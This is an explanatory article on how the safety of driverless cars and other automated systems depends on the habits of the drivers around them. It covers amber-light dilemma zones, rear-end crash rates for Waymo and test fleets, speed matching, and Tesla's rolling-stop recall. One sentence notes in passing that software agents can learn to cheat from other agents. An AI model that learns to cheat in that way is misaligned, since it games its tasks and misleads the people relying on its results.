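# When an AI's safe behaviour depends on how the people and machines around it behave

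## How one agent's safety can depend on everyone else's habits

If a car stops at an amber light when the driver behind expects it to go on, that driver may run into it. The law in many places requires the car to stop, and with a different driver behind, or in a town with different habits, stopping would be the safest choice. Many actions that look safe in isolation depend on what others do next. This matters especially for automated systems, because designers settle a system's behaviour in advance, often for thousands of copies, and then release it among people and machines they do not control. The problem arises for cars, aircraft collision-avoidance equipment, and software agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own.

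Most of the evidence comes from driverless cars. A driverless car does all the driving within set conditions, such as a particular city in ordinary weather, with nobody ready to take over. Engineers call this Level 4 automation. Sensors locate nearby road users, software predicts where each will go over the next few seconds, and a planning program picks a path and a speed. The largest American operator is Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet. Its service reached 14 cities in September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) put its fleet at roughly 4,000 cars. In California alone, the cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that September, according to state regulator data cited in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

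### Habit, convention, norm and law

A habit is what most members of a population do, whether or not a rule allows it. The US National Cooperative Highway Research Program had a team measure drivers' habits at amber lights by filming 83 approaches to traffic lights in five states in 2009 and 2010. In each lane, the team logged the last car to go through and the first car to stop. Of the drivers about two seconds from the stop line when the light changed, 95.3% went through. Of those about six seconds away, 96.8% stopped. At four seconds, 56.4% stopped and 43.6% went through, so a driver following one of these cars could do little better than guess whether it would stop.

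Traffic engineers call this stretch of road the Type II dilemma zone. *VISTA-DZ* (2026) gives the usual definition, the interval over which drivers' measured probability of stopping lies between 10% and 90%. In a Type I zone, a car is too close to stop comfortably and too far away to clear the junction in time. Good timing of the lights can eliminate the Type I zone but not the disagreement among drivers about whether to stop, which NCHRP expects to persist at every amber light, however long it lasts.

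A convention is a habit that each person follows because they expect the others to follow it. Driving on the right is a convention, while brushing one's teeth in the morning is only a habit, since nobody does it because the neighbours do. The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard analysis in 1969, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still describes it as arguably the received view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Lewis requires that everyone conforms to the regularity, expects everyone else to, and has roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes. Each person must also prefer general conformity so long as nearly all the others conform, and must equally prefer general conformity to some rival regularity if nearly all followed that one. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows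 it, and so on. Few habits on the road meet a test that strict, so the looser definition above is more useful for traffic.

Brian Skyrms and Peter Vanderschraaf treat conventions as correlated equilibria, in which people match their actions to a shared external signal and nobody gains by ignoring it. Traffic lights fit this theory well. Green and red work because each goes with one action. Amber can lead a driver to stop or drive on, so the driver behind has to guess which the driver ahead will do.

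A norm is a standard of conduct, written or unwritten, that a group expects its members to follow and may enforce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people prefer to follow a norm provided they believe that others follow it and that others think it ought to be followed. Lewis held that conventions tend to become norms, because someone who breaks one acts against everyone's preferences, including their own, and invites reproach. Margaret Gilbert replied that conventions need not become norms, since rational agents could keep up a convention without ever reproaching anyone for breaking it.

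In Britain, amber means "stop" under The Highway Code's *Light signals controlling traffic*, unless a car has already crossed the line or is so close that pulling up might cause an accident. American law varies by state. By NCHRP's count, 37 states let drivers enter the junction at any time during the amber, which Americans call yellow. Nine forbid it unless stopping is impossible or unsafe. Louisiana, Rhode Island, Tennessee and West Virginia forbid it unless the car can clear the junction before the red.

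A common practice can be a habit, a convention or a norm, and the law may require something different. Suppose that nearly every driver in a town who is four seconds from the line drives on instead of stopping. If they do it to save time, and would do it on an empty road, it is a habit. If each does it because the driver behind is counting on it, it is a convention. If drivers also sound their horns at anyone who stops, it is a norm as well. The law may have required all of them to stop the whole time. An outsider watching the junction would see the same cars doing the same thing in each case. *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* draws on the economist Robert Sugden to make a similar point about driving in an unfamiliar country, where it is harder than one might think to work out whether there is a convention and what it is.

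### Safety belongs to a pair

A system's policy is the rule it uses to choose what to do in each situation. Its surrounding population is the people and machines whose behaviour affects whether those choices turn out safely. Expected harm depends on both, so we can write it as H(policy, population). Stopping is safer than going on for a particular population P if H(stop, P) is smaller than H(go, P), but that inequality may not hold for another population.

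Safety tests can easily overlook the other drivers on whom a vehicle's safety depends. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, object that existing test programmes centre on the vehicle. They think assessors should ask whether it makes safe decisions when interacting with traffic and avoids creating or worsening dangerous situations. Yet one of their own tests leaves out the driver behind. In simulation, another car cut in front of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, which passed a case if there was no collision. It passed all 36 cases but over-reacted in 81% of them. Each case specified the speed and distance of the car cutting in but included no car behind, so over-reacting could not cause a rear-end crash. The same system also drove whole trips in a simulated town full of traffic, where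 it crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as an average human driver.

### The amber light in numbers

A small calculation shows how the verdict can flip. All the numbers in it are invented.

Let q be the share of following drivers who expect the car to go on. If the car stops, a follower who expected it to go on hits it with probability 0.02, and a follower who expected it to stop never does. A rear-end crash counts as 1 unit of harm. If the car goes on, it collides with crossing or turning traffic with probability 0.001, and that crash counts as 10 units. Then

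expected harm of stopping = q × 0.02 × 1 = 0.02q

expected harm of going on = 0.001 × 10 = 0.01

Stopping and going on are equally risky at q = 0.5. Two towns can have the same car, light and junction but different values of q. Where q = 0.2, the risk is 0.004 for stopping and 0.01 for going on, so stopping is safer. Where q = 0.8, the risk of stopping rises to 0.016 while the risk of going on stays at 0.01, so stopping is more dangerous even though it looks cautious.

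Driving on through a yellow light is also dangerous. In 2017 a self-driving Uber entered an Arizona junction on yellow at 38 mph and was hit by a driver turning left across three lanes, who thought the last lane was clear. Business Insider's *Police* quotes that driver's statement. *A Review on Drivers Red Light Running Behavior Predictions* (2020) links right-angle crashes like this one to more severe injuries, and rear-end crashes mostly to minor ones such as whiplash. The invented weights therefore lean in the right direction, but this doesn't show that their sizes are right. Red-light cameras push drivers towards stopping, so their effects offer a way to check the sizes.

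The Federal Highway Administration's *Safety Evaluation of Red-Light Cameras* (2005) compared crashes at 132 American camera sites with the number its statistical model predicted without cameras. Right-angle crashes fell by 24.6% (379 crashes) and rear-end crashes rose by 14.9% (375 crashes), so there was about one extra rear-end crash for each right-angle crash avoided. In the invented example, at q = 0.5, stopping causes ten extra rear-end crashes for each crossing crash avoided. However, the example's weights favour stopping far more than the recorded crash costs do. It counts a crossing crash as ten times as bad as a rear-end crash, whereas costs after the cameras were installed averaged about $41,500 for a right-angle crash and $26,000 for a rear-end crash, a ratio of 1.6. The example therefore shows how the choice can depend on q, but not what a car should do at an actual junction.

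The cameras were still worth having on average, saving between $39,000 and $50,000 per site per year. The savings were largest where right-angle crashes had been common relative to rear-end ones. Results varied across the seven jurisdictions. In one, right-angle crashes fell by 40%. In another, they barely changed and rear-end crashes rose by 8.5%, though that rise was within the margin of error. The study did not measure what following drivers expected, so we can't tell how much of the variation comes from q.

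### When the fleet changes the habit

So far we have treated q as fixed, but it can change because drivers learn from the cars in front of them. If more of those cars stop at amber, the drivers behind come to expect it, and q falls.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, 80% of human drivers at this distance keep going, driverless cars always stop, and followers' expectations match what they see. If driverless cars make up a share s of traffic, then q = 0.8 × (1 − s).

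| Driverless share of traffic | q | Harm of stopping | Harm of going on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.0160 | 0.0100 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.0128 | 0.0100 |
| 37.5% | 0.50 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 60% | 0.32 | 0.0064 | 0.0100 |

Each driverless car would do less harm by going on if the share of driverless cars is below 37.5%, and by stopping if it is above. The right policy for one car depends on how many others run the same policy, so a developer who tests a single prototype can get an answer that is wrong for the finished fleet.

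When a fleet makes up a large share of traffic, a single car is safer following whichever policy the rest of the fleet already follows, much as driving on the left is safer where everyone does it. If a fleet makes up 60% of traffic and always goes on at amber, q is 0.92, and a lone car that switched to stopping would raise its expected harm from 0.01 to 0.0184. If the whole fleet stops, q is 0.32 and stopping is safer. The fleet does less harm overall if it stops (0.0064 against 0.01 per car), but a fleet growing from nothing has to pass through the range where stopping does more harm than going on, with more rear-end crashes during that time.

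The formula is crude. Some of the followers will be driverless cars, which a developer can program to leave room for a stop. If all of them do, q falls as the square of (1 − s) and the crossover comes at about 21%. Human followers could also learn faster, because a car with visible sensors on its roof is easy to recognise and drivers may form a separate expectation about such cars while they are still rare. But they may hardly learn at all if they meet one only every few months. Waymo's 4,000 cars come to fewer than 300 per city on average, far less than a third of any city's traffic, although Stumpf relays a report that the company wants 20,000 by the end of 2027.

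### Three failures and three remedies

A policy that does not suit the population around it can fail because it surprises others. Waymo (2016) describes a case from August 2016, at a crossing where drivers often failed to stop for pedestrians. One of its test cars detected a pedestrian entering the crossing and began to brake. The test driver took over and also braked, which the company describes as firm but ordinary braking for that road, and the vehicle behind hit the car. Crash reports filed in California include many rear-end collisions with self-driving cars, though the number alone does not show that surprise caused them.

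Others may also exploit the system if its behaviour is too predictable. A driver waiting to turn left who expects driverless cars to always stop at amber can start the turn the moment the light changes, but risks a collision if one of the cars is too close to stop. Pedestrians can similarly exploit a car that always yields.

Finally, the system may copy a bad habit. Of the 4,820 vehicles that NCHRP's team recorded in the dilemma zone, 127 ran the red light. A system that learned to drive by imitating those drivers would learn to run some red lights, just as software agents can learn to cheat from other agents. But avoiding bad habits can make a system more likely to surprise others, since the easiest way to be predictable is to do what everyone else does. Karl Iagnemma, who ran the self-driving software company NuTonomy, favoured fitting in. "Humans violate the rules in a safe and principled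 way," Iagnemma said in Transport Topics' *It’s No Use Honking. The Robot at the Wheel Can’t Hear You*, and driverless cars might have to do the same, though someone would still have to decide which violations are principled.

The remedies are to change the system, the people or the rule. The system can change how it carries out an action instead of switching to the other one. Suppose the car in the invented example slowed earlier and more gently, so that the chance of a surprised follower hitting it fell from 0.02 to 0.01. The threshold would then move from q = 0.5 to q = 1, and stopping would never be the worse choice, whatever the town's habits.

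Enforcement, training or clearer signals can change what people do or expect. Another option is to change the rule, which can mean altering the law or, at a junction, the timing of the lights. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Red light running* reports a Philadelphia study that tried both approaches. Lengthening the amber by about a second cut red-light violations by 36%, and cameras then cut the remaining violations by 96%.

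The rule for timing amber lights takes into account how fast people actually drive. On a level road, the standard formula sets the length of the amber at the driver's reaction time plus the approach speed divided by twice the braking rate. NCHRP recommends a reaction time of 1 second and braking at 10 feet per second squared. Where the approach speed hasn't been measured, it recommends using the posted limit plus 7 mph, because that is close to the speed that 85% of drivers stay under. On a 45 mph road, this allowance for speeding lengthens the amber from 4.3 seconds to 4.8. Engineers cannot keep adding time, though, because drivers adjust to the timing. The Federal Highway Administration warns that if the amber lasts too long, drivers may start treating it as an extension of the green.

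## Rear-end collisions with driverless cars, 2014 to 2026

Drivers who don't expect a car to stop sometimes run into the back of it, so a fleet of unusually cautious cars might have more rear-end collisions than human drivers do. People have said this about self-driving cars since California began collecting their crash reports in 2014. In a large share of the crashes involving these cars, another vehicle did run into them from behind, but the share would also be large if the cars had few crashes of other kinds. To find out whether caution is a hazard, we need to compare how often per mile other drivers hit these cars with a human benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads.

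In a front-to-rear crash, the striking vehicle runs into the struck vehicle ahead of it.

### The California test fleets

In 2015, Brandon Schoettle and Michael Sivak of the University of Michigan compared the crash records of three companies testing self-driving cars in California with the national average. The self-driving cars crashed more often per mile, but there were so few crashes that the 95% confidence interval, the range of rates reasonably compatible with the data, included the national average. Schoettle and Sivak found the self-driving cars at fault in none of the crashes. Favarò and colleagues then analysed the California crash reports from September 2014 to March 2017. According to Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), most of those reports described another vehicle running into the back of a self-driving car that was stopped or nearly stopped.

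In *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, Goodall (2021) found that other drivers hit automated cars from behind 17.2 times per million miles in automated mode, nearly five times the rate of 3.6 for human-driven cars. The human figures came from naturalistic driving studies, which use cameras and sensors in people's cars to record everyday driving, including bumps that nobody reports. The gap narrowed when Goodall compared driving in similar surroundings, so some of it came from where the cars drove. More of these collisions happened while the automated car was stopped than while it was moving.

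Goodall's result is the best support for the claim that self-driving cars are rear-ended unusually often, but the cause is unclear. Goodall saw no apparent change in the rate after 2015, even though developers kept improving their software. If the cars' clumsy braking was to blame, the improvements had not fixed it. Another possibility is that people were following too closely in city traffic and rolling into whatever stopped in front of them.

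### Which collisions count

California required companies to report every crash that caused any property damage. Human drivers generally have to report only crashes that injure someone or cause more than about $1,000 of damage, and many don't report even those. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says that around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. Virginia Tech Transportation Institute's *Automated Vehicle Crash Rate Comparison Using Naturalistic Data*, which Google commissioned, says that a full record of self-driving crashes can't be fairly compared with an incomplete record of human ones.

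The same problem affects the national data. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes under a Standing General Order since 2021. Until June 2025 the order covered almost any physical contact, so a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park could appear as a crash.

Researchers can deal with this in several ways. They can use human data that include minor bumps, as Goodall did. They can estimate how many human crashes are missing and add them. They can count only crashes serious enough that most people report them, such as those in which an airbag deploys, but this leaves far fewer crashes to study. Or they can discard the automated cars' trivial crashes, but then they have to decide which ones are trivial.

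### The Insurance Institute's study

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, took the last approach for the Insurance Institute. They started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, which covered 977 separate incidents after duplicates were removed. They then dropped incidents that happened off public roads, were not really crashes, or happened while a person was driving. Removing two more with accounts too incomplete to judge left 736 incidents.

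For each crash, the three authors read the company's written account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors and a company's name. If two of them agreed, they used that answer, and they discussed the rest. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted both groups, 22% of the 736 crashes, as police-reportable.

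Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage in enough detail to calculate rates. Its cars were in 64 of the police-reportable crashes while operating without a human driver, over about 50 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The human benchmark uses police-reported crashes and federal mileage estimates from the same urban areas and years, excluding motorways because Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use them. Overall, Waymo's crash rate was 68% below the human rate.

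In two-vehicle front-to-rear crashes, Waymo's cars ran into another vehicle twice, and other drivers ran into Waymo's cars 13 times. The 13 crashes come to 0.26 per million miles, against 0.43 for human drivers, a rate ratio of 0.60. At the human rate, there would have been about 22. The study's abstract describes Waymo's rate as 40% lower, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.35 to 1.03, which includes 1, or no difference. We therefore can't conclude from this study that other drivers hit Waymo's cars less often. The study is strong evidence that they don't hit them much more often, because at twice the human rate we would expect about 43 crashes instead of 13.

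Teoh and colleagues point out that the human benchmark includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating it doesn't make a car safe. This matters less for crashes in which the car is hit from behind, because the driver behind comes from the same population whether or not the car in front is a Waymo. The two cases differ in how, where and when the car in front drives.

Those differences could be large. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and 41% happened in the dark, compared with 27%. The human figures also cover whole urban areas, so those for San Francisco include Oakland, although Waymo drove mainly in San Francisco itself. The study had no mileage broken down by speed limit or time of day, so it could not adjust for any of this.

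The result also depends on which crashes the Institute's researchers thought a reasonable person would report. Jang had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, apply a written version of the same test to a similar set of crashes, and it judged 26.8% of them reportable or possibly reportable, against the Institute's 21.6%. If the Institute had been that much more inclusive about rear-end crashes, its count of 13 would have become about 16 and the ratio about 0.74. But the Institute's researchers think their count is, if anything, too high. Only 68% of the crashes they marked "yes" had any police involvement on record.

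### Why the two studies cannot be lined up

Most of the drop from 17.2 to 0.26 comes from what each study counted, so the figures don't show that the cars became 66 times better. The human rate also falls between the two studies, from 3.6 to 0.43, and nobody thinks that human drivers improved eightfold. Of the 262 front-to-rear crashes in the Institute's sample, 209 were too minor for its test, and Goodall's method was designed to include crashes like those.

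The fleets also differed, since Goodall studied a period when companies were testing cars with a human ready to take over, while the Institute's rates cover cars with no human driver. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, gives NHTSA's own breakdown of crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. Rear-end collisions made up 57% of the crashes in which a safety driver was aboard with the automation engaged, and 25% of the crashes without a safety driver. Results from test fleets may therefore not carry over to driverless ones, although these shares don't show which kind of car other drivers hit more often per mile.

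Crash rates also vary with the choice of roads and companies, even within one city. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared human, supervised and driverless fleets in San Francisco and listed rates from 14.1 to 63.9 crashes per million miles.

Goodall and the Institute could both be right if other drivers bump into automated cars more often at walking pace but hit them no more often at higher speeds. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph, but it has no comparable figure for human drivers.

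### Waymo's own totals

In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Waymo's researchers compared its driverless cars with human drivers over 56.7 million miles and sorted crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Waymo now publishes regular updates using the same methods. The latest, announced in September (Waymo, 2026), covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026.

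Waymo counts 88 front-to-rear crashes in which someone was injured, 48% fewer than the 169 that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. An airbag deployed in at least one vehicle in 34 front-to-rear crashes, 41% fewer than the expected 57. Both differences are statistically significant.

These totals explain why rear-end collisions seem so typical of driverless cars. Front-to-rear crashes made up 48% of the roughly 183 injury crashes involving Waymo's cars, compared with an expected share of about 17% for human drivers. The share is almost three times as high, even though Waymo's cars had only about half the number of front-to-rear crashes expected for human drivers, because other kinds of crash fell much further. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, for example, fell by 96%.

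| Study | Front-to-rear crashes counted | Automated cars, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goodall | Struck only, including minor contact | 17.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Teoh and colleagues | Struck only, police-reportable | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Waymo | Struck or striking, with an injury | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Waymo | Struck or striking, with an airbag deployed | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

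Waymo's totals combine crashes in which its car was struck with those in which its car struck another vehicle. Human drivers are in each role about equally often, since a two-vehicle front-to-rear crash has one striking and one struck vehicle. A fleet that never ran into anyone but was hit as often as human drivers are would therefore have about half as many front-to-rear crashes as they do, and Waymo's reductions are close to half.

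Jang compared driverless crashes from all companies between 2021 and 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated car struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times it was struck (ratio 0.121, 95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23). If the same ratio holds for Waymo's totals, other drivers ran into its cars in about 78 of the 88 injury crashes, compared with an expected 85, and in about 30 airbag crashes, compared with an expected 28. On this rough estimate, other drivers hit Waymo's cars about as often as they hit human-driven ones, and nearly all of the benefit comes from Waymo's cars rarely running into anyone else.

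The airbag estimate is the more reliable of the two. Waymo raises its human injury benchmark because it assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the expected total would be about 115 instead of 169, and other drivers would seem to hit Waymo's cars over a third more often than they hit human-driven ones. Some correction is clearly right, since companies have to report every injury crash, but the 32% is a national figure and may not fit these cities. Empty cars also lower the injury count, since about half of the Waymo cars in the Institute's police-reportable crashes had nobody inside. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo makes no correction for unreported airbag crashes.

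### What the struck cars were doing

Most of the automated cars struck from behind had stopped, whereas many should have been braking if caution causes rear-end crashes. Wiacek reports that rear-end collisions made up 31% of the 1,437 crashes involving light vehicles, and that the automated car was the struck vehicle in 97% of those collisions. Of the struck cars without a safety driver, 78% had stopped, 13% were moving at a lower steady speed than the vehicle behind, and only 9% were slowing down. Of those with a safety driver aboard and the automation engaged, 68% had stopped and 17% were slowing down.

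Braking may play only a small part in these collisions, since city cars spend a lot of time standing at red lights, at stop signs and in traffic jams, and people roll into them. But "stopped" covers both a car that has waited 20 seconds at a red light and one that halted a second ago on a clear road. To judge how much braking matters, we would need to know how long each car had been stationary and whether the driver behind had reason to expect the stop.

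Jang's ratio of 0.121 has the same problem. It comes from quasi-induced exposure, which uses the number of crashes in which a car was struck as a stand-in for miles driven. This works if the chance of another driver hitting a car depends only on how much the car is on the road. If the car's own braking makes rear-end crashes more likely, the struck count goes up and the ratio goes down, so the car looks better at avoiding collisions than it is.

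Jang looks for this bias by checking how often cars were stationary at impact. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, 65% of the automated cars were stationary, against 6% of the human-driven ones. In rear-end crashes, the shares were 52% and 65%, and Jang concludes that the data don't show the bias there. I think that's the wrong test for abrupt braking, because a car hit while braking is still moving. Abrupt braking could therefore explain why the automated cars had the lower stationary share in rear-end crashes. There are other possible reasons, so the figures neither confirm the bias nor rule it out.

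### Fault and contribution

The driver behind usually gets the blame for a rear-end crash because they should have left enough room to stop. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a safety model, starts from the same rule. But a car can help cause a crash without being at fault. If it stops suddenly with a clear road ahead and a tailgater hits it, the tailgater may be legally responsible, but the crash would not have happened if the car had kept going.

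Teoh and colleagues recorded which vehicle struck the other and which contributed most to the crash. Among 53 police-reportable front-to-rear crashes across all companies, the automated car was the striking vehicle in three (6%). They judged that it was, or may have been, the primary contributor in seven (13%). So in at least four crashes, the automated car may have been the primary contributor even though it was not the striking vehicle.

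Seven of 53 is still a small minority, but it may be an undercount, because the judgments relied on accounts written by the companies. Jang found signs that this matters. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle. A language model given only the companies' accounts identified it as the striking vehicle in just seven of the 26, even though it was told to ignore fault and go by the contact. Human readers may be harder to mislead, but they worked from the same kind of text.

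Insurance figures are even less useful on this point. Waymo cites a study of 25 million driverless miles that found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers. Those are liability claims, which mostly depend on who was at fault. When someone runs into the back of a robotaxi that braked for no reason, the insurer of the driver behind will usually pay, so the crash won't count as a claim against the robotaxi.

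Waymo's safety totals avoid that problem by counting crashes regardless of fault. But they include a crash only if something touched the Waymo car, because police data don't list vehicles that nobody touched. Suppose a driverless car stops suddenly, the driver behind stops just in time, and a third driver hits the second car. The driverless car may have set off the crash, but the comparison would leave that crash out. The human benchmark has the same gap, so this need not favour either side, unless driverless cars stop unexpectedly more often than people do.

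### Needless braking

Phantom braking is an error in which a self-driving car brakes hard because its software has mistaken something harmless, such as a shadow, for an obstacle. It differs from caution, such as slowing for a pedestrian who looks about to step out, even if the pedestrian stays on the kerb. Missy Cummings, an engineer who has advised NHTSA on automated vehicles, argues that phantom braking is an important cause of rear-end collisions with self-driving cars, and that experts were too quick to blame drivers for following too closely.

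A developer can reduce braking for things that aren't there by improving the car's perception, without adding risk elsewhere. But if the car brakes for real hazards that human drivers would ignore, reducing that braking raises the risk of hitting whatever is in front.

Crash totals don't show whether a driverless car braked needlessly. Wiacek's figures suggest that, over four years, about 23 driverless cars were slowing down when another vehicle ran into them. Some of these cars, and some of those recorded as stopped, may have braked needlessly. Most needless braking probably doesn't lead to a crash, so it never enters the federal data.

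### Data that would show caution causing crashes

Reports of each rear-end crash would need to include the struck car's speed and braking over the last ten seconds or so, the distance to the vehicle behind, and what the car was braking for. Someone outside the company should be able to check from the sensor recordings whether the hazard was real. These reports would show how many crashes followed unusual braking, but not whether the braking raised the risk. For that, researchers would also need to know how often the cars braked in the same way without a crash. They could then work out the chance of a collision when a car brakes hard with someone close behind, and compare it with the same figure for human drivers.

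Since June 2025, the federal Standing General Order has had minimum damage thresholds similar to those in police reporting. This makes comparisons with human drivers easier, as Teoh and colleagues note, but it also excludes many of the light bumps that Goodall's result depends on from the data. Waymo's totals combine all of its software versions, so they can't show whether its move to a more assertive driving style changed how often other drivers hit its cars.

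An experiment would be more convincing. A company could randomly assign its cars in the same cities to two versions of its software that differ only in how readily they brake, then count the rear-end collisions. If the less cautious version was struck from behind 0.26 times per million miles, as in the Institute's study, and the more cautious one twice as often, each version would need about 94 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Waymo has already driven more than the two combined. If caution raised the rate by only 20%, each version would need about 1.7 billion miles. Counting near misses would give an answer sooner, but only if researchers first established how often near misses of each kind turn into crashes.

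## Breaking traffic law because other drivers do

A company can make its driverless cars less surprising by having them drive more like human drivers. But human drivers often speed on clear roads, roll through stop signs and cross solid lines to get round parked vans. Copying these habits might make a driverless car safer among them, or it might only add another car that breaks the law. Much depends on whether anyone relies on the habit. Drivers on a fast road expect the car ahead to keep up, for example, but nobody's safety depends on a car rolling through a stop sign at an empty junction.

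### Matching the speed of traffic

In August 2014, Dmitri Dolgov, the lead software engineer of the Google project that became Waymo, told Reuters that its cars could exceed the speed limit by up to 10 mph when the traffic around them was speeding. He said research had shown that keeping to the limit can be dangerous when other cars are going much faster, according to ITS International's *Google’s self-driving cars can ‘exceed the speed limit to aid safety’* (2014). Britain's Department for Transport replied that speed limits would still apply to driverless cars, according to BBC News' *Google's driverless cars designed to exceed speed limit*.

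The best-known research of this kind is David Solomon's 1964 study for the US Bureau of Public Roads. Solomon compared the reported speeds of about 10,000 drivers who had crashed on rural highways with the speeds of 290,000 drivers using the same roads. Drivers going slightly faster than average had the fewest crashes per mile. The rate was higher for drivers going much faster or much slower, so its graph is U-shaped.

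Ezra Hauer suggested an explanation in 1971. The more a car's speed differs from that of the traffic, the more often it passes other cars or they pass it, and each pass is a chance to collide. Suppose the next lane carries 20 cars per mile, all doing 65 mph. If a car keeps to a limit of 55 mph, 200 of those cars will pass it every hour, or about 3.6 for every mile it drives, whereas none will pass it if it also drives at 65 mph.

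Later studies cast doubt on the slow side of the U-shaped curve. Many of the slow cars in crash records were slowing to turn or had just pulled out, so the danger may have come from the manoeuvre rather than a low cruising speed. When the Research Triangle Institute left turning vehicles out of a similar analysis in 1970, much of the extra risk at low speeds disappeared.

Craig Kloeden and colleagues at the University of Adelaide avoided this problem in 1997 by comparing 151 cars that had been travelling freely before an injury crash with 604 cars that passed the same places under similar conditions. They worked out the crashed cars' speeds from physical evidence. On streets with a limit of 60 km/h (37 mph), the risk of an injury crash roughly doubled with each 5 km/h above the limit. Slower cars had no measurable extra risk.

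The economist Charles Lave reported in 1985 that American states with a wider spread of speeds had more road deaths, while average speed made little difference. But statewide totals can't show which drivers crashed. Gary Davis showed in 2002 that the same pattern can appear even if driving at a different speed from other drivers doesn't affect anyone's risk.

Matching faster traffic also lengthens stopping distance, which the count of passes doesn't measure. For timing amber lights, NCHRP assumes that a driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 10 feet per second squared. Under those assumptions, a car going 55 mph stops in about 406 feet, while a car that started at 65 mph would still be going about 37 mph at that point.

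Matching traffic can therefore be defended on fast multi-lane roads where nearly everyone is well over the limit, though even there a car can often move to the slow lane instead. On city streets, where robotaxis do most of their driving, the Adelaide results are evidence against it. A large fleet also influences the speed it is trying to match. On a road with one lane each way, a fleet that matches speeding traffic helps to keep it above the limit, when it could hold everyone behind its cars to the limit by obeying it.

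In November 2015, police in Mountain View, California, stopped a Google prototype that was doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with traffic backing up behind it. Fortune (2015) reported that the officer wanted to find out how the car chose its speed and to teach its operators about impeding traffic, but the speed was lawful and the officer issued no ticket. Google had capped these prototypes at 25 mph for safety, so the car could not have kept up with traffic whatever its software had predicted about the drivers behind it.

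### Tesla's rolling stops

In October 2020, Tesla released a feature that let some of its cars go through stop signs without stopping. It was part of the test version of Full Self-Driving, a system that steers, accelerates and brakes but needs a driver to watch the road and be ready to take over. The feature worked only at all-way stops, junctions where every approach has a stop sign.

Tesla described the feature in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a form that manufacturers file when they recall a vehicle. The car could roll through a junction at up to 5.6 mph if the driver had switched the feature on and every road into the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less. The car also needed a good enough view and had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any condition failed, it came to a complete stop.

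Tesla met NHTSA to discuss the feature on 10 and 19 January 2022. The next day it decided to recall 53,822 cars, and it switched the feature off with a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the feature, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, said there had been "no safety issues". Insurance Journal (2022) quoted him as saying that the car slowed to about 2 mph and carried on if the view was clear.

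NHTSA could act without a crash because federal law bars manufacturers from selling vehicles with defects that pose an unreasonable risk to safety, and the agency counts unsafe design choices as defects, even when they are deliberate. The recall report describes the risk as a higher chance of collision when a car enters an all-way stop without stopping. The absence of crashes is weak evidence against this risk, since Tesla did not say how often its cars had rolled through. Even a million rolling stops without a crash would be compatible with a true rate of up to about three crashes per million.

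The low speed counts in the feature's favour, since a car doing 5.6 mph and braking at 10 feet per second squared needs less than four feet to stop once the brakes are on. Its weakness was that the conditions about other road users depended on what the car had detected. If the cameras missed a cyclist, the software would treat the junction as empty and keep the car rolling. A full stop would have allowed another second or two for the car to detect the cyclist, or for the supervising driver or the cyclist to notice the mistake.

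The feature also had little to do with avoiding surprising other people. None of its conditions required a driver close behind who expected the car to keep moving, so the car would roll through even when a full stop would have surprised nobody. Rolling stops are a common habit that mainly saves time, not a convention.

### Red lights and wrong lanes

In October 2025, NHTSA opened a much larger investigation into traffic violations by Teslas using Full Self-Driving. It covers about 2.88 million cars, and NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries. Most reports describe cars entering junctions against a red light or moving into lanes for oncoming traffic. In others, cars went straight on from turn-only lanes.

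Six of the company crash reports describe a Tesla that ran a red light and then hit other vehicles. Four of those crashes injured people. In at least some incidents, the car seems to have stopped fully and then set off while the light was still red. Several happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where NHTSA understands that Tesla has since taken action.

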